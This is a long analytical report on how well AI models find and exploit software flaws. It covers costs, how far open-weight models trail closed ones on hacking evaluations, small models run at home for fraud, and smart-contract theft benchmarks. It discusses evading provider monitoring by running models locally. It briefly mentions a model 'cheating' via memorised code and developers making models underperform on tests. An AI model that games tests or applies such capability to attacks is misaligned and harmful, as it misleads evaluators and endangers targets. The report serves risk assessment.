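DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the kind of cheap, open-weight model that Fort had in mind. It found flaws at the lowest cost, and 79% of its reports were distinct flaws, close to GPT-6 Sol's 84%, so cheap models don't always overwhelm their users with false alarms. Kimi K3 cost far more, and only about half its reports held up, partly because some of its test programs took too long to build. But when the cost of checking reports is included, DeepSeek's advantage over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from more than threefold to about 12%.

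The models differed more in how many flaws they could find at all. GPT-6 Sol found six times as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 29 times as many as GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's own low-cost model. More searching didn't close the gap, since in the last third of the budget GPT-6 Sol found 43 more flaws and DeepSeek's model found two. Many fresh, independent runs might have served DeepSeek's model better than a few long ones, but Kim and colleagues also found that models often read the faulty function and failed to notice the flaw, which wider coverage can't fix.

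At equal quality, then, the better choice of model depends on how many flaws the buyer needs. The cheap model, DeepSeek, could not have supplied 100 flaws within the budget tested, but a buyer who needed only a few would have had good reason to choose it. By the study's estimate, based on what Microsoft's reward programme offers for each type of flaw, DeepSeek's 19 flaws were worth $68,000, or about $330 for every dollar spent on the model. GPT-6 Sol's flaws were worth more than four times as much in total, but only about $70 per dollar spent.

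## How far open-weight models trail on hacking tests, and what they cost

Anyone can download the DeepSeek model that found Windows flaws for $11 each. Closed models found many more, so it matters a lot how soon open models catch up. The lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the lag for hacking, 4 to 7 months. It had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

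AISI treats the lag as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards.

Most of the open-weight models in these tests are very large, so the tests compare open models with closed ones and cheap models with expensive ones. They provide little evidence about the small models in AISLE's experiments, or about models that people can run at home.

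### Reading a lag in months

One of AISI's two kinds of test is a set of narrow tasks that each require one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The comparison used 70 of the 96 tasks because older models had attempted only those. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

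The second test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI averages a model's progress over ten runs.

AISI measures lag by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two release dates. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February), a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

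The published estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag describes the best open-weight model of the time, and V4-Pro doesn't really fit it. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier of hacking even then, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must be more than seven months.

CAISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, so the four-month figure has independent support. The seven-month figure is weaker, as AISI acknowledges, because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. Why models get stuck is also unclear. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

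How far open-weight models appear to trail can depend heavily on the test. In late 2025 CAISI compared several models on two older hacking benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, scored below Claude Opus 4 on both, although Opus 4 was more than five months older. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, from August 2025, beat Opus 4 on Cybench (49.5% to 46.9%) but was far behind on CVE-Bench (42.2% to 66.7%). Judged by Cybench alone, open models trailed Opus 4 by less than three months, but on CVE-Bench they still hadn't caught up.

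### The price of a hacking task

The July comparison also includes some of the few published figures for what a hacking task costs. AISI calculated the costs in the table from the developers' advertised prices.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed cost / open cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
| Narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
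| Network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |

The costs per narrow task cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved on every attempt. This restriction is sensible, since a model could otherwise look cheap by stopping early, but it leaves out the difficult tasks, where the models differ most. The two pairs also solved different sets of tasks, so the $0.28 and $6.12 figures can't be used to compare DeepSeek's model with GLM-5.2.

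The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If attempts on harder tasks cost the same as on the easy ones, V4-Pro would be cheaper per success than Opus 4.5 as long as it succeeded more than 2.2% as often. GLM-5.2 would have to succeed at least 40% as often as Opus 4.6. V4-Pro can therefore fail most of the time and still cost less per success, provided it sometimes completes the task. The real thresholds are probably somewhat higher, because a stuck model tends to keep working until it runs out of tokens.

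The $1.19 cost of a V4-Pro network run is about one cent per million tokens, far below the model's list price. This is probably because the service discounts text it has already processed, and an agent resends the record of its work to the model at every step. At DeepSeek's September off-peak price for new input, the same run would cost at least $66. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers and warns that real costs may differ from its estimates. A criminal who rented V4-Pro from a host without the discount would lose most of the saving.

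These cost differences hardly matter for a single attack, but they could decide whether it is worth attacking many targets that yield a few dollars each. A thousand tasks would cost $12,500 with Opus 4.5 and $280 with V4-Pro.

### Kimi K3 on the network

AISI published the July comparison before it had tested Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the model on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. The table combines that assessment's results with the top US models' average score of 76.2% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome web browser. The average comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

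| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Runs that finished the network (of 10) | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Most severe exploit outcome (of 41 flaws) | – | 0 | 20 |

(The 6 and 7 are the results of the two most reliable models. The other figures in the last column are averages.)

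Kimi K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model of any kind to finish it, in April, so the lag was about three months if measured by first completion. Kimi K3 looks further behind on average results. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so another ten runs could easily have produced no completions or three.

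An attacker may care more about the single completion than the average, because an attack that stops at step 17 may earn nothing and the attacker can try again. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The security firm Irregular found something similar with other tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models had begun solving them about half a year earlier, in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved none of a harder set of tests that involved research on real software. Irregular thinks open models now have much of the necessary knowledge but are less reliable over long operations.

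### Where the gap widens

ExploitBench shows most clearly what the open models couldn't yet do. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 flaws, all since patched, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

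The benchmark divides the work into 16 capabilities. The lowest involve reaching the faulty code or making it crash. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program inside V8. Software checks each capability, with no human or AI judge.

CAISI scores a model by the share of 656 capabilities it demonstrates across 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32%, or about 210 capabilities, but it never reached arbitrary code execution, and a criminal can't do much with a program that merely crashes. The best US models scored 2.4 times as high as Kimi K3, which understates their lead in complete exploits, since they had 20 on average and Kimi K3 had none.

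The scores vary a little between reports. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its early July report and at 24% in its Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. That difference is a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2, but far smaller than the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models.

The gap was much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, the same two models scored 21.4% and 57.2%, a difference in hacking that a general knowledge test would not have predicted.

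Closed models had also only recently begun to build exploits. In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and that no other model they compared under the same conditions had done so on any. A flaw counted if at least one of six trials succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt was lower. Anthropic ran its own models, but the benchmark's developers checked the results.

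ExploitGym, from several universities and a German research institute, is a broader test. It uses 898 patched flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), V8 and many open-source projects. The model again starts with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to break into a running copy of the software and retrieve a hidden code. The standard test turns off several of the software's usual protections.

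Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including break-ins through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36, which narrows the difference from about tenfold to about sixfold. The second pair is the better measure of danger because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are both closed, so ExploitGym doesn't measure the open-weight lag directly, but it does show how much models can improve during that lag. Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6 in June, four months after that model came out. If it also matched Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, it could build about a tenth as many exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced. A four-month lag was small in 2025, when models improved more gradually, but in the spring of 2026 it covered what AISI calls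 some of the largest jumps it has seen.

### Differences between the tests and a real attack

The simulated network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the final step. These conditions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. It is harder to predict how defenders would affect the open-weight models' lag. The lag would grow if stronger models also set off fewer alarms, but it would be hidden if alarms stopped every model at the same early step.

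A token limit could cut off a slow model that would eventually succeed. AISI checked this for the narrow tasks by repeating the comparison on all 96 with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the original limit, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. Token limits also don't account for the large differences in price between models. For the $85 that one network run cost with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy 71 runs with V4-Pro. Extra runs help if a model sometimes succeeds, as Kimi K3 did, but not if it always stalls at the same point.

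AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. A criminal group could also train an open-weight model on hacking, which it can't do freely with a closed one. Probably few groups have the skill, but only one needs to train such a model and share it.

UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with US models whose external safeguards were off, as CAISI had done for GLM-5.2, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Suppose a closed model finishes the network in seven attempts out of ten, as the best one did, and Kimi K3 finishes it in one. If the closed model's safeguards stop more than six attacks in seven, Kimi K3 will complete more attacks for the same number of attempts. Stopping that many may not be hard, because a long attack involves hundreds of requests, any of which could trigger a filter or get the account banned.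 Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop any of the hacking it attempted in the assessment.

Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale, so most criminals would first get hacking ability at that level from an open-weight model or a closed one with weak safeguards. The lag therefore understates how much a new open model adds to what criminals can do.

### August to December 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model, in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own scores. On CyberGym, which tests work on known flaws short of a full exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests a harder stage, Mythos 5 led by 78.0% to 54.4%.

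GLM-5.3 nevertheless scored more than double its predecessor on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, a model four months older. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai says the hacking ability emerged during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes what a model does with its knowledge. If so, a developer can greatly increase a model's hacking ability without making it larger.

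In May, Anthropic predicted that models on the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had arrived. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but tests by the firm Irregular also showed clear progress. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model.

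Irregular also found a problem with tests that use public code. Researchers inserted flaws into open-source software, and in about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs examined, recalling the original code helped the model identify them. Closed models also recall public code, but an open model that catches up with a closed one is usually newer, and its training data may include more discussion of the flaws in a public benchmark. This could make the lag look shorter than it is.

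Estimates for the autumn still differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several benchmarks, and places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier was 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's latest result gives a shorter lag of about four and a half months. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi model, released in October, matched the Claude model, released in June, on three new simulated networks.

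*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first network, which has antivirus software on every machine and takes 23 steps to complete. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, in which the model starts outside the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, neither difference is meaningful, and one model could still be moderately better than the other. AISI didn't test exploit building, where GLM-5.3 had been furthest behind.

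Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the average cost per success, including failures, was $140 on the first network and $420 on the harder version. AISI estimated that the older and easier network would take an expert 20 hours, which would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks. It might have done better without the cut, but AISI had no uncut version to compare it with.

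Attacks on real, widely used software cost far more than these simulations. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a test environment. Each success used about $1,000 of computing. The research cost over $100,000 in total, partly because the team had to build a realistic offline environment, so the average for the six was about $17,000. Attacking more versions would lower that average, since most of the spending was a fixed cost. The team also spent around $100,000 on Chrome without success. The latest Firefox attacks had relied on an unpublished flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Mozilla fixed it in October.

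Closed models have meanwhile improved again. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed all 12 of their attempts at it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newer models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

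## What can be run on consumer hardware

Most people can use a model as large as Kimi K3 only by renting it, but they can run a small enough model on a home computer without a supplier. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines how much harm is possible with only modest computing power. Puri, who works at RAND, defines "low-compute" models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and argues that rules aimed at large models leave a serious gap for models below that size.

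### Shrinking models

Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A model's score is its average on six general benchmarks. For score levels from 30% to 50%, Puri found the 25th-percentile size of the models that had beaten each level by a given date, meaning a quarter of those models were that size or smaller. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

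The "more than 10X" figure for "competitive" scores in the paper's abstract is a little generous, because 35% was a fairly low threshold when the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The figure is also older than the paper's date suggests, because the leaderboard closed in February 2025.

The measure depends on what people upload. Suppose one model with 7 billion parameters and 20 models with 70 billion pass the bar, so the 25th percentile is 70 billion. If hobbyists then upload 20 slightly altered copies of the small model, the 25th percentile drops to 7 billion, although nobody has built a smaller model that passes. But some of the improvement is certainly real. Meta's Llama models got better with each version at every size, and the small ones ended up not far behind the large ones, at around 45%.

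### Four simulated campaigns

Puri then estimated the computing needed for four kinds of campaign, basing the scale of each on reported cases. The email fraud estimate is based on a 2015 case in which the network equipment company Ubiquiti lost more than $46 million. The political campaign estimate is based on a network of fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.

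| Campaign | Assumed output | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | 2,500–25,000 emails | 15–30 days |
| Political posts from fake accounts | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Fake sexual images used for extortion | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | one spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |

Puri estimated the hardware these campaigns would need without running them. Puri measured how much work a chip does to produce one text, image or audio clip, multiplied that by the number required, and divided by the time available. This gave the processing speed and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read stored data) each campaign would need. Puri repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the assumed ranges, including model sizes from 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri then multiplied the upper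 estimates by ten to cover overlooked work, such as researching victims, and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

One Nvidia V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra could cover a large part of the estimated range for each of the four campaigns, and neither chip is subject to US export controls. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri says they would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. The paper describes this hardware as "consumer-grade", which fits the M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, but is slightly inaccurate for the V100, an old data-centre chip.

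A rough calculation for the emails gives a similar answer. The largest version, 25,000 emails of 500 tokens each, is 12.5 million tokens, or about ten tokens a second over 15 days. A model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each has to read 60 gigabytes from memory for every token if it writes one email at a time. At that rate it needs about 580 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and a V100 has about 900. With the tenfold margin, the job needs six or seven chips.

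But a 60-gigabyte model doesn't fit on a V100, which has at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Puri's two measures leave out memory capacity. To make the model fit, the owner would have to store each parameter less precisely, a kind of compression called quantization, which usually makes the model's output somewhat worse.

The estimates also cover only the volume of output, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models this small could carry out the campaigns. The email simulation assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, which is probably the hard part. At the September price of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, writing all 12.5 million tokens would cost $8.25. Computing costs would hardly have affected the profit from a $46 million fraud that criminals carried out years before such models existed.

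### Frontier performance on one graphics card

Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card to match frontier performance. Its example is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500. At about half a byte per parameter, and with some memory reserved for the text being processed, the card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models that can run on such cards and another to the best models overall, then measured the average gap between the lines.

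| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (combines several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better answer) | 12.4 months |

The data end in August 2025, so they can't be compared directly with newer figures for open-weight models of any size. Those models have trailed the frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a gap of 93 days on 3 December.

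The main objection to all these figures is that benchmark scores overstate what small models can do. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer. In Epoch AI's own data, Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from ten months earlier. But on MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, compared with 77% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On that test, it was roughly level with Claude 2.1, which was then more than 20 months old.

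Puri argues that small models are good enough for fraud partly because Claude 3.5 was very persuasive in experiments and several open models of under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in LM Arena. But overtaking a model on one measure doesn't guarantee matching it on another. Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model in that size range, ranks above the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in LM Arena but scores 11 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. A persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Puri also cites, is better evidence because it tested small models directly. It found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive as many larger ones when writing political messages.

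Longer tasks leave less memory for the model itself. Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters assumes about 8,000 tokens of text in progress, which take up 6.6 gigabytes. At 20,000 tokens, a typical length for a reasoning model's output, the text takes up about 15 gigabytes, which leaves room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. A hacking agent that has to keep track of hours of work would therefore need a smaller model or some way to shorten its records.

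### What happens to a $100 bill

Online models have been getting cheaper too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks at different dates, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond, for example, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

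If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $100 now will cost $7.69 in one year and 59 cents in two. But Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows with time. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate is probably more relevant to fraud, since models have been able to write a convincing email for years.

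Other researchers find slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that list prices fall 71% a year when capability, speed and other features are held constant.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | $100 after one year | After two years |
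|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | $7.69 | $0.59 |
| Roodman and Bye, two-year-old ability | 4.7-fold | $21 | $4.53 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | $10–$20 | $1–$4 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold | $29 | $8.41 |

(The second row assumes that the 4.7-fold rate continues for two more years.)

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also finds a much slower fall than Roodman and Bye, and does not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen. The results differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow whichever model is cheapest at each date, so a buyer gets the full saving only by switching repeatedly. Someone who builds a system around one version and keeps it would save little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the prices of versions already on sale fall by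 only 14% a year, and that they rose when weighted by use.

The table's figures are for a fixed level of ability. People who always want the newest model may pay more each year, because newer models often write much more before they answer. Toby Ord makes this argument, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability still falls fast. Both can be true. Epoch AI has found that the average output of reasoning models grows fivefold a year. At a constant price per token, a $100 bill for the newest model would become $500 after a year, even as last year's ability became much cheaper.

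The same ability can also become less valuable to a criminal over time. An email that got past spam filters in 2025 may not get past those of 2027, and the offender would then need a better model to earn the same money.

### Reasons to run a model at home

Online prices are so low that saving money is a poor reason to buy a graphics card. Someone could buy about 3.8 billion output tokens from V4-Flash for $2,500, enough for 300 campaigns of Puri's largest email type.

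A model on a home computer is attractive for misuse because it needs no account, nobody else sees the requests, and no company can cut off access. Anthropic could ban the extortionist who used Claude Code, because the work ran on its service. Puri expects such bans to make offline models more attractive.

In the profit equation, the card adds to the fixed cost but may lower the chance of arrest. If an arrest would cost the offender $250,000, lowering that chance by one percentage point would pay for the card. The reduction may be smaller than that, because the AI company is only one of several that could notice a fraud. Emails, phone calls and bank transfers still pass through businesses that keep records.

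Running a model also takes electricity and maintenance time, and the time can cost more. Electricity costs about $54 for a month of continuous use if the machine draws half a kilowatt and power is 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. An hour of maintenance a week at $50 an hour comes to $2,600 a year, more than the price of the card.

For harder crimes, the biggest drawback of running a model on consumer hardware is lower quality. The open-weight models that did well on AISI's simulated networks are far too large for the card. V4-Flash, one of the cheapest models to use online, is also too large. It has 284 billion parameters and would need about 153 gigabytes of memory even after the compression that Epoch AI assumes, nearly five times what the card has. The uncensored Llama that gave the most usable fraud advice in AISI's study would fit easily, as would GPT-OSS-20b, which raised false alarms in AISLE's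 tests.

An offender can also rent chips and run an open-weight model on them. This avoids the developer's monitoring and allows a larger model, but it requires an account with the company that owns the chips.

### Rules based on computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. US export controls restrict the sale of powerful chips. Both policies are based on the idea that dangerous models need a lot of computing power, but every model in Puri's simulations falls below the EU threshold and runs on unrestricted chips. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a 30-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold only after about 56 trillion tokens.

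Lowering the limits would catch a lot of legitimate work. Puri estimated the computing needed for five ordinary uses, including predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, and reports that each needs more than any of the simulated campaigns. This claim conflicts with the paper's own assumptions. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so even the smallest version of the political campaign would need about 10,000 trillion operations. Puri estimates at most 100 trillion for a day of call transcription and at most 1,000 trillion for a day of screening a company's email. The policy argument still holds, because training a single recommendation engine takes at least a million trillion operations, more than either text campaign at its largest.

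Rules for large models can still be useful. Puri accepts that they limit harms that grow with computing power, such as mass surveillance. They also cover the models that are best at building exploits. And they can give early warning. If general abilities take 6 to 12 months to reach a home computer, testing the largest models shows roughly what people will be able to run at home a year later. Epoch AI writes that this short lag has direct implications for AI policy.

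Puri would prefer regulators to test what models can do, whatever their size, but notes that such tests go out of date and that a dishonest developer could make a model underperform on them. Filters can struggle to catch phone scams because a scam script can look much like the script for an ordinary sales call. Puri's remaining suggestions, which include defensive AI, public education and better protection of the other things an attack requires, don't depend on controlling the model. The email simulation shows why such protection could work. The attacker starts with company accounts that have already been taken over, so securing those accounts would stop the campaign regardless of which model wrote the emails.

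## Smart contracts: hacking skill measured in simulated stolen money

Researchers can find out what a model costs to run, but they usually have to guess how much a successful attack would earn. An exception is smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. A researcher can copy a contract, attack the copy and count the simulated money stolen.

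### Putting a price on a theft

A smart contract is a program that might run a currency exchange or a lending market, carrying out users' instructions without a bank or clerk to approve them. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, explain that every computer on a blockchain network gets the same result from the same starting state and instructions. A researcher can therefore recreate the blockchain as it stood on a given day, let an AI agent attack the copy, and convert the agent's gains to dollars at that day's exchange rate.

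Real attacks can cause very large losses. Xiao, Killian and colleagues cite Balancer, an exchange that lost over $120 million to one attacker in November 2025. Contracts are also hard to defend once they are running. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, a 2026 paper on defending contracts, points out that developers often can't change them, and that the owners may be anonymous and have no channel for reporting flaws. It also argues, as Carlini and colleagues did for obscure software, that AI makes neglected targets worth attacking. An attacker can also see how much money is at stake in a contract.

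### SCONE-bench

In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, which Xiao and colleagues built with support from Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. It contains 405 contracts that thieves attacked between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets a copy of the blockchain, the contract's code, a large balance of simulated currency and 60 minutes. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 units more of the blockchain's own currency than it started with. Software checks the balance, so nobody has to read a report and decide whether the flaw is real. This removes most of the cost of checking, which exceeded the cost of the model in the scans of FreeBSD and browser extensions.

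Ten models, with up to eight attempts per contract, together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The models may have remembered some of the attacks, since people write a lot about these thefts afterwards. Xiao and colleagues therefore reported separate results for contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of 34 such contracts and took up to $4.6 million.

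Counting dollars shows differences that a success rate hides. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Each run counts as one success, but Opus 4.5 also attacked other contracts with the same flaw. ExploitBench, which awards credit for technical steps, cannot record this kind of difference.

The disadvantage is that a few rich contracts dominate the totals. Two of the 19 successes supplied 92% of the $4.6 million, which leaves about $22,000 each for the other 17. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from 13 contracts, nearly all of it from the one where it beat GPT-5. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount thieves took from it. The amount depended instead on how much money the contract held, so a model's total depends heavily on whether it happens to solve the richest cases.

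Over a year, the best models in the study went from exploiting 2% of the recent contracts to 56%, and the simulated money they stole rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, doubling roughly every 1.3 months. Without the two richest contracts, the final total would be about $370,000, which still means doubling about every 1.9 months.

Xiao and colleagues also write that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. This claim is too broad, because the figure comes from 34 contracts and the benchmark excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people. Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) counts 255 cryptocurrency hacks in 2025, with losses of $4.04 billion. The simulated $4.6 million is about 0.1% of those losses.

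### Mythos Preview and a stricter test

In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues reported results on 12 newer contracts, all from thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next model. It was the only model to succeed on all 12 contracts, which accounted for most of its lead. They tested only Anthropic's models, so the results don't show how well cheap models from other developers would have done.

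The amount stolen in simulation had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That can't continue for long on these 12 contracts, because Mythos Preview has already succeeded on all of them and they hold a limited amount of money. The $35 million can't be compared directly with the earlier $4.6 million, because the two figures come from different sets of contracts.

Peng and colleagues got a very different result in March. They gave five agents 22 contracts that thieves had attacked since mid-February 2026, with up to six hours for each. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit, although the best agent had identified 65% of the flaws in a separate test. The agents often couldn't work out how a contract interacted with others, or gave up after several failures.

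Older models can't be the main explanation, because one of the five agents used Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model that had succeeded on 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. But SCONE-bench allowed eight attempts and gave the agent information about the contract's balances and markets. Peng and colleagues made agents gather more of this information themselves, and their 22 contracts may have been harder. SCONE-bench's conditions aren't unrealistic, since a competent criminal group could prepare its tools once and try repeatedly. The two studies show that the same generation of models can look either very dangerous or harmless, depending on the set-up.

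Tests based on past thefts can also leak the answer, because the blockchain keeps a public record of the real attack. Park and Gleason's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* found that an agent succeeded in 10 of 20 cases when it could see later transactions, and in 2 of 20 when it couldn't.

### A scan of 2,849 contracts

All of these tests used contracts with a known flaw. This makes calculating profit impossible, because a real attacker would also have to pay to search contracts that turn out to have no flaw. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws.

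| GPT-5's scan | Total | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

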